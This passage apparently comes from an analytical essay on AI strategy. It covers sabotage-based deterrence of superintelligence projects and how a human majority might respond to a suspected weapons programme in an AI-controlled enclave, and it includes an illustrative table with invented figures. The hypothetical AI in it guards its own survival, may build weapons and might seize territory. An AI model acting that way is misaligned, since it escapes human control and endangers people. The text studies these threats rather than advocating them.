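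### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a response that doesn't depend on a treaty. It addresses states racing to build *superintelligence*, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that succeeded might dominate its rivals, and one that lost control of its AI might endanger everybody, so rivals would have good reason to sabotage the project first. If every state expects this, none should try to race ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

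Their ladder of responses starts with spying, followed by covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, then physical attacks on the same targets, and finally wider hostilities. They argue that a state couldn't reliably protect its project, because missiles can reach any data centre above ground, and building one underground would take three to five times as long and leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff.

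Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A country retaliates after a nuclear attack, which nobody could miss, but it would have to sabotage an AI project before anything dangerous happened, based on a guess about what the project might become. No obvious line separates a large commercial training run from a bid for dominance, and a rival that made its breakthrough through better methods might not need a conspicuous data centre. Critics also object that sabotage may only delay a project whose software exists in several copies, and that a state might go to war over an attack on its data centres.

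Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate some of this criticism. They recommend that states agree on what each step means, build data centres far from cities, and use inspections, perhaps by AI, to tell dangerous projects from ordinary services. These measures would help, but they bring back the verification problem that the threat of sabotage was supposed to reduce. The critics' point about evidence seems the most serious, because a state that sabotages early has to accept many false alarms.

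In an enclave, the AI may run on the same computers that control its factories and design its weapons, so it might interpret even limited sabotage as an attempt to kill it. An agreement could require the AI to run on separate computers from its industry. The majority could then disable a suspicious factory without threatening the AI's survival, but the majority would also learn exactly where the AI was.

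### Matching the response to the evidence

A needless demand for access does much less harm than a needless war, so the majority can demand access on much weaker evidence than it would need to go to war. The table compares four responses, using invented figures on the scale where a missed weapon counts as 100. Each threshold is the level of suspicion above which a response has a better expected result than the one before it. For access, the comparison is with waiting.

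| Response | Chance of stopping the weapon | Cost if needless | Worth choosing above | Likely retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for access | 20% | 0.1 | 0.5% | Refusal, or a similar demand in return |
| Cut-off of inputs | 30% | 1 | 8% | Expelled inspectors, a drive for self-sufficiency |
| Sabotage | 50% | 5 | 17% | Cyberattacks on the majority |
| Force | 80% | 30 | 45% | War, including use of any finished weapon |

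On these figures, a 5% suspicion would justify a demand for access, and a 34% suspicion would justify sabotage but not force. The majority could also combine responses or, if it had time, start with a mild one and see how the enclave reacted.

A demand for access needs little public proof, because the majority can present it as routine. It is more likely to succeed if the enclave expects to gain by agreeing. Jervis notes that before the 2003 war the United States and Britain did not try to assure Saddam that he would stay in power if he gave up his weapons.

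The majority can cut off supplies only if it persuades every important supplier to take part, so the evidence must convince governments and companies that would lose money by doing so. Such sanctions work only while the enclave needs imports, and Iklé expected them to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones.

Covert sabotage needs no public proof, which accounts for much of its appeal and its danger. Officials could order it on evidence that no outsider had checked, and a peaceful enclave might blame the majority for ordinary breakdowns. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the precedent of Stuxnet, the computer program that damaged Iranian centrifuges. It slowed enrichment without starting a war, but Iran later built a far larger programme.

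Using force requires the strongest evidence, which the majority is least likely to have early in a programme, when force is safest. At that stage the enclave has no weapon to use in reply, but its work still looks like ordinary industry. By the time the evidence is clear, an attack might set off the weapon it was meant to prevent. Bombing may also leave the majority knowing less about the programme than before, as it did in Iran.

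### Relying less on detection

The majority can reduce the harm from an undetected weapon by building defences such as filtered air, stored food, vaccines that factories can adapt quickly and spare copies of important software. If these cut the harm from a missed weapon from 100 to 20, the threshold for the original intervention would rise from 4.8% to 20%. The majority could then ignore most weak signals, and an innocent enclave would be much safer.

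Defences have to suit the weapon, though, and an AI might invent a weapon that nobody had prepared for. Defences could also alarm the enclave, since a majority that no longer feared retaliation could attack at little risk. The United States and the Soviet Union banned nationwide missile defences in 1972 for this reason, believing that neither would strike first while both were vulnerable. An air filter or a vaccine is less threatening than a missile shield, but an enclave that relied on the threat of retaliation for its safety might not see much difference.

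Limits on chips, electricity and dangerous materials make a weapons programme less likely in the first place. If they cut the initial probability of a programme from 5% to 1%, evidence that is ten times as likely with a programme as without one would raise that probability to only 9%, instead of 34%.

The most direct alternative is never to grant an AI a closed territory. If the AI merely owned property under the majority's laws, the police could follow up a faint suspicion with a search warrant instead of an ultimatum, and refusing the search would itself be an offence.

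This has drawbacks too. An AI with no secure place of its own may see more to gain from trying to seize one, and it might reject a bargain that lets its former enemies search it at will. As a compromise, the majority could lease it land for a fixed term, while owning the power stations and keeping a permanent right of search. None of this would help if an AI had already taken over an existing state. If the majority does have a choice, it has to decide before there is any evidence about how the AI would rule, and it might not be able to take the territory back without a war.
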